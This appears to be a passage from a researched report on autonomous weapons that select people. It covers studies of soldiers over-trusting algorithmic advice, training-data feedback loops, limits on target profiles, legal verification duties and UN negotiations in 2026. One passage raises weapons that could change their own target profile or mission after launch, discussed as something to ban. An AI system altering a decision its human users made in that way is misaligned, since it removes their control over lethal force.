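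*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. For only the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are about 8% and 18%. The public had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

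Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates the groups' distrust of the advice. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the number of all easy rounds with algorithmic advice, so the figure seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change.

Another of their results is relevant to the 95% and 99% figures in the test report. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests measured the right thing, but if they used the wrong labels, a good score gives soldiers a reason to trust those labels.

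The experiment could not measure what people overlook when no alert appears. On the invented street, the ordinary detector gives no alert for 71 fighters. An operator who had learned to rely on it might hardly look at them.

### The Australian experiment

The closest thing to a trial of an armed camera is a study by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, which the Australian Army Research Centre published. In 2024 they had military cadets sit at a screen and act as gunners of a remote weapon, 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. In half the clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers added text to some clips to imitate the labels of vision software.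 Some of these labels were correct and others were wrong.

Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for the cadets to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 other cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

The object the person held had a large effect on the cadets' decisions. In the researchers' model, when someone in military clothing had a wrong label, the chance of a correct decision was 94% if he held a rifle and 32% if he held a camera. In the blurred clips, the figures were 87% and 20%. The camera had an unusual shape, and most cadets evidently took it for a weapon.

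The cadets decided correctly 78% of the time in clear footage and 69% in blurred footage. The paper also gives figures of 69% and 63%, which it describes as how often cadets were right when they should have shot, and it concludes that they hesitated to fire. That is inconsistent with their success against rifles. The figures would fit if they were precision, the share of shots that were right. On that reading, about three in ten shots in clear footage hit somebody with a camera or a phone. If half the clips showed weapons, the cadets shot about 94% of the people they should have shot (the recall) and about four in ten of those they should have spared.

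The study does not rule out that labels influence decisions. In clear footage, cadets were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. With so few decisions for each kind of label, the margin of error on that gap is at least eight percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake. They might trust a real system for longer if it erred less often or less obviously. In 45% of the answers about wrong labels in the blurred clips, cadets said the label had made the decision worse.

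The scoring matters most for the spread of a wrong definition. The briefing told cadets that civilians in the area carried weapons and that a weapon did not identify an enemy. But the researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot a person who produced a rifle or gun, or spared one who produced a camera or phone. This was reasonable for these clips because the armed actors were openly hostile. Still, the study, like a test with shared labels, included no armed person whom the cadets should have left alone.

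The three experiments disagree less than they seem to. Holbrook's participants mostly followed the robot's advice, which they could not check, while the Australian cadets could look for themselves and mostly did. An alert based on the armed-soldier image is a harder case than either, because a soldier who checks it will see that the man does have a rifle and a camouflage jacket. None of the experiments tested an alert that was right about the object but wrong about the person. The claim that such alerts mislead operators is therefore still unproven, though evidence on over-trust makes it more plausible.

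### When the people struck become training data

Finally, a wrong definition can spread through the army's own records. Suppose soldiers strike all 316 people the ordinary detector flags, and clerks record them all as enemies. The records then show every strike as correct. Engineers use the footage to train the next model, with 316 pictures labelled "enemy", of which about 29 show a lawful target. The 71 fighters the detector missed are labelled as civilians.

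The 97 people whom the first detector misread did not match the armed-soldier image, so flagging them was a recognition error. The new data labels them as enemies, which turns that recognition error into a specification error for the next model. If that model learns to flag people like them, its testers will count that as a success, because the test labels come from the same records.

Parts of this loop exist. Ukraine's platform supplies constantly updated combat data, so footage of attacks is reused as training material. The United States has reportedly presumed that dead men of military age were combatants, and SIPRI (2024) points to research on forces treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. No public evidence shows that any army has combined these practices by training a model on pictures of people whom it labelled as enemies because it had struck them. Combat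 footage can also have reliable labels, for example when the target is a tank.

There is better evidence for a less dramatic kind of feedback. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people marked data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Annotators who start from the old model's boxes and labels could let its mistakes through in the same way, even if nobody fires a shot. SIPRI describes a similar risk while a system is in use, because software that adapts to its users' choices can take on one operator's prejudices. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), Viveros Álvarez adds that developers increasingly train models on artificial data from other models, which makes it harder to trace where a mistake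 began. Neither of these last two arguments is backed by measurements for weapons.

An honest army could record the people it struck as "unknown" until someone identified them. Engineers training a model to separate enemies from civilians would then have to leave out the pictures of those people. They would keep the easy cases, such as men in uniform with rifles and families with shopping, and the next model would again learn the armed-soldier image.

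## Changing the definition or limiting its use

An army that learns its cameras are flagging hunters as threats can collect better pictures, rewrite the target profile, or switch the gun off in areas where people hunt. Engineers will probably start with the pictures, because they can improve those without asking anyone to define a fighter.

### Better pictures and more classes

New training pictures reduce recognition error. Footage of western Iraq would probably help a model that fails in that desert, and pictures of local hoes, pipes and crutches would reduce how often it misclassifies them as rifles. New pictures would not help the hunter, because he is carrying a real rifle.

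Adding classes can help a little more if the difference that matters in law is also visible. Suppose 100 people with long guns pass a camera in a month. Ten are fighters, and 60 of the others wear the uniform of the police or a security firm. If engineers add a class for those uniforms and program the gun to ignore anyone in it, 40 matches remain: the 10 fighters and 30 shopkeepers and hunters. The share who are fighters rises from 10% to 25%. The gun still fails to detect any fighter without a visible weapon, and it now also ignores a fighter wearing a guard's jacket.

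Engineers could also add an "insurgent" class, but annotators would have to guess who belonged in it. Local annotators might help because they would know, for example, if men in the area commonly took rifles to weddings. They could tell the army that its definition was wrong before anyone trained a model on it. In doing so, they would be using their knowledge of their neighbours to correct the specification rather than to label images.

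### Testing against who people really were

To expose a specification error, testers need pictures of people whose status was established independently of the picture, and pictures of people the gun is not meant to shoot. Article 36 similarly says of an imagined weapon that homes in on engine heat that testers should not try it only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it targets armoured vehicles.

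Actors in a mock town have known roles, but they play fighters as the organisers imagine them, so their costumes could reproduce the image of the armed soldier. An army could also film its own bases, where payroll records distinguish soldiers from cleaners and soldiers wear jeans off duty. Those pictures would be cheap and reliably labelled, but they would show the army's own people instead of the enemy's.

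Prisoners are a closer match. An army could search its old street footage for people it later captured, if a court or review board had weighed other evidence of what they did. But soldiers mostly capture people they already suspected, so the test would leave out fighters nobody had noticed. After a strike, investigators can also establish who somebody was from relatives, employers and hospital records. Thorough investigations are rare, and investigators are more likely to look into a strike if someone has complained about it.

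These sources have different faults, so testers would learn most by using several. Rare cases would need the most work. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a gun would shoot fewer than one in a hundred surrendering soldiers, they would need to test it on about 300 different surrenders without a failure. An army would probably have to stage most of them.

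The UN expert group's December 2025 draft recommends that states test these weapons in realistic simulations and reduce bias in their data sets (GGE on LAWS). It does not specify how testers should establish the correct labels, so an army could follow the recommendation and still test against faulty ones.

### Telling the gun whom to spare

Designers can also add conditions that stop the gun from firing. The profile might become "person with a long gun, unless he has his hands up, is lying wounded or wears a red cross". These exceptions can correct errors that better rifle detection cannot, since a surrendering soldier with a rifle on his back fits the original profile.

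Each exception is also a profile that relies on visible signs. Mud may cover a medic's armband, and a man leaning against a wall with internal bleeding looks much like a man resting there. An enemy can also pretend to be wounded.

Article 36 objects more broadly to lists of protected things. A gun that spares only those who show a recognised sign reverses the legal presumption that people are civilians and leaves them to prove that they are protected. If it became known that a red cross stopped certain weapons, people might misuse the emblem, which could endanger real ambulances. A commander would also have to predict how the target profile and its exceptions would interact.

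The group's most practical worry is that armies would use such a weapon in more places because it seemed safer. If the exceptions halved the number of protected people shot in each street, but the army then put guns in three times as many streets, the total would rise by half. Article 36 suggests requiring operators to assume, when they estimate civilian harm, that the exceptions will not work. This seems sensible, because the gun would then be used only where it was acceptable without the exceptions, and any people they spared would be an added benefit.

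Some exceptions are easier to manage, such as Article 36's example of a ship whose missile defences stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross the line of fire. The sky around a ship contains few kinds of object, and an aircraft shows up on radar whether or not its pilot means to signal.

### Equipment instead of people

Designers can also leave people out of the profile. Armed forces usually use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which lawyers call military objectives by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use or intended use. A school is civilian until soldiers turn it into a barracks, and it becomes civilian again if they leave. The ICRC thinks generalized target profiles are badly suited to such objects, because people have to recognise them as targets from subtle clues in the context. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states to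 restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, in addition to banning those that target humans.

This restriction reduces specification error because a tank's shape is closely tied to its function, and civilians rarely use tanks. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is a harder case because it began as a civilian vehicle and may return to civilian use the same day.

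People would still die under such a rule. A shot at a tank may kill its crew, who may be trying to surrender, or hit someone walking past. Article 36 accepts this because it objects to machines identifying people as targets, not to every weapon that harms people. An armed camera over a street would lose most of its purpose. It could still fire at drones or armoured vehicles, but a human sentry would have to deal with a man carrying a rifle.

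### Area, time and the presence of civilians

Limiting where and when a gun operates changes who could match its target profile without changing the profile itself. The number of civilians a gun can be expected to match is the number who pass each hour, times the hours it is switched on, times the share who fit the profile.

If a gun is programmed to fire at any human, every civilian fits its profile. But if it guards a fenced strip between two armies that one civilian enters every ten years, and is on for a single night, the chance that it will match a civilian is about 1 in 3,650. A gun with the narrower profile "person with a long gun" would match about 30 civilians in ten hours on a street where 300 civilians pass every hour and 1% of them carry long guns. The cruder profile is more than 100,000 times safer in this comparison, entirely because of where the gun is.

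The expected number of civilians matched also depends on how long the gun is switched on. If the gun on the strip stayed on for ten years, it could be expected to match one civilian. On the street, switching the gun on for only six minutes after an attack would reduce the expected matches from 30 to 0.3, assuming people kept walking past as usual. In practice, most would run indoors, and some of those who came out with guns might be defending their homes.

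Short periods also keep the commander's information current, since a street that was empty at noon may be full of children when school ends. Article 36 argues that a person must make the legal judgement close enough to the attack for it to still be relevant.

An army can also limit the number of shots. If the gun stops after one shot until a soldier has looked at the result, it cannot repeat a mistake unchecked. The December draft includes limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also recommends that states keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects" (GGE on LAWS). The expert group had already recommended limiting targets, duration and scope in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

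There is a precedent in the rules on landmines. One treaty protocol allows armies to use certain mines only in marked areas that soldiers monitor, with fences or similar barriers to keep civilians out. Fences decay, and the soldiers may have to flee and leave live mines behind. Designers can make an armed camera switch itself off after a set time or when it loses contact with its operator, so such a rule should work better for cameras than it did for mines.

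None of these limits protects a soldier who surrenders inside the fence or helps the gun find fighters. A gun that is off for 23 hours a day cannot find anyone who attacks during those hours, and a commander under pressure may be tempted to leave it on.

### The duty to verify a target

Under the First Additional Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into four tasks. A sentry who sees a man with a rifle would first gather information, perhaps by watching him or radioing the command post. He would then judge how reliable the information is, since the picture may be blurred or an informant may have a grudge. Third, he would make the legal characterisation, deciding whether the law allows soldiers to attack the man. The last task, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the man in his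 sights is the one he has been assessing, and not somebody who has just appeared in the same place.

To show how people and machines can share these tasks, Sari uses the SPICE-250, the Israeli guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like. In standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer leaves it to the user's rules whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may strike something else.

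Sari then imagines a more independent weapon based on this one. Its users send it to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery in an area, without knowing where any are. The weapon searches the area, classifies what it finds, ranks the matches, divides its attack among them and tracks each chosen target until it strikes.

| Task | What people do before launch | What the weapon does after launch |
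|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect intelligence on the enemy's equipment | Searches the area and detects vehicles |
| Judging reliability | Set how certain a match must be | Compares each match with that standard |
| Legal characterisation | Decide that both types of equipment are lawful targets, and set the profiles | Applies that decision to each vehicle |
| Individuation | Cannot do it, because they do not know of any particular vehicle | Selects a vehicle and tracks it until impact |

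The weapon does more of the verifying than the Harpy, because it relies on learned proxies and must track its target between detection and impact. If it also continued to learn after launch, it might change its own target profile and so alter the legal decision its users had made. Article 36 suggests prohibiting profiles that change during use, and the December draft has a similar safeguard against systems that significantly modify their own mission.

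This division of work requires people to settle the legal question for a whole category before launch. They can do this for enemy air-defence vehicles but not for "people with long guns" in a city, because some of those people are lawful targets and most are not. Someone or something would have to decide on the spot whether each person is a lawful target. An armed camera that fired by itself would therefore take over the task that Sari's weapon leaves mainly to people.

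The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to bystanders, which is impossible without knowing which target the weapon will choose and who is nearby. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon could send its data to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but he reports near universal agreement that current AI is not good enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful. A gun that followed this rule would hardly ever fire on a busy street.

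### Whether a machine may do the checking

The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, so it wants the user to assess every possible strike before switching the weapon on. Sari replies that there is no particular target to check at that point. He argues that if machines may never do any of the legal checking, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He would let machines do any part of that checking that they can do to the standard the law sets for people.

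His argument is strongest where lawful and unlawful targets are mixed. If everything that could trigger a weapon is a lawful target, as when only enemy missiles are flying towards a warship, the weapon's users have in effect checked each target in advance. The ICRC therefore combines its position with strict limits on targets, places and times. In an inhabited street, the user cannot check everyone beforehand, and the machine cannot yet be relied on to check them afterwards.

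Sari would limit what armies may delegate. In his view, soldiers must be involved, other things being equal, if they could feasibly verify the target themselves and would do it more reliably than the machine. He would allow an army to delegate the whole duty only if the machine can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. This might be the case when waiting for a human check would destroy nearly all of an attack's military advantage. A missile seconds from a ship could qualify, but a man walking towards a post usually would not if a soldier is already sitting at the screen.

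### Ban, regulate or wait for better machines

The ICRC and Article 36 want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because the weapons can make errors. Article 36 also considers it dehumanising, for soldiers as well as civilians, to reduce people to data points and kill them for producing certain sensor readings. Greater accuracy would not remove this moral objection. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a practical objection from the UN human rights office, which warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of these weapons unless states prohibit them.

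Other governments think existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate sees no convincing case for new restrictions. He argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye denies that the expert group's wording on human judgement and control creates any new legal standard, and opposes basing a treaty on the group's work.

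Some officials expect technology to solve much of the problem. Britain told the expert group in 2019 that new technology could improve military decisions and allow smaller, more precise weapons in cities. Vice Admiral Whitworth, when he ran the NGA, was hopeful about models that detect potential threats. Technology may well improve recognition, but a better camera at the corner would still not show who people are.

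Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, wants machines to inform soldiers and a person to decide whether to kill. The software's definition of a threat would still determine which people the software pointed out.

The ICRC's proposed ban would not remove that definition either, because it would not cover decision-support systems. An army could comply by adding a soldier who presses a button. Sari writes that some delegations in the UN group similarly worry that a weapon could fall outside the rules if a person merely approves whatever the machine proposes.

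Armies would lose the most military advantage from a ban in places where the armed-soldier image reliably identifies lawful targets, such as trenches between two uniformed armies with no civilians nearby. Even there, a ban would protect wounded and surrendering soldiers whom the guns might otherwise shoot. Armies would lose much less in a city, because there would be few lawful targets for the guns there anyway.

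### The rules at the end of 2026

American policy is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Sari still cites in its January 2023 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban weapons that target people. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A gun is semi-autonomous if a soldier picks out the man at the corner and the gun then follows and shoots him, but autonomous if it finds the man itself. Neither definition limits how the gun's designers may describe him.

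In September 2025 the UN expert group considered a definition of "identify" that referred to matching a person or object against a "pre-determined target profile". Sari found that this definition does not appear in the drafts of December 2025 or June 2026, and the December draft does not use the term "target profile".

The idea remains in different wording, such as the December draft's "parameters of the target(s)". The June draft refers to people determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics, and leaves out weapons whose users determine the specific target or group. It would therefore exclude a gun that follows and shoots a man a soldier has picked out, as would the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

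The drafts did not explicitly ban targeting people. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in an online consultation asked for an explicit ban in January. The ICRC was still asking for one in August.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. It covers what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability. Two days later, AFP reported that 128 countries had agreed the text but that it was not yet public (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

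Delegates had changed the text considerably in the last week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from that week, the chair explains why he removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and later complained that a few delegations had proposed many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

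In November, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument.

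The expert group now has two years to do this and to recommend whether the result should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as saying that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. States have not yet agreed which of these categories an armed camera that selects people belongs to.
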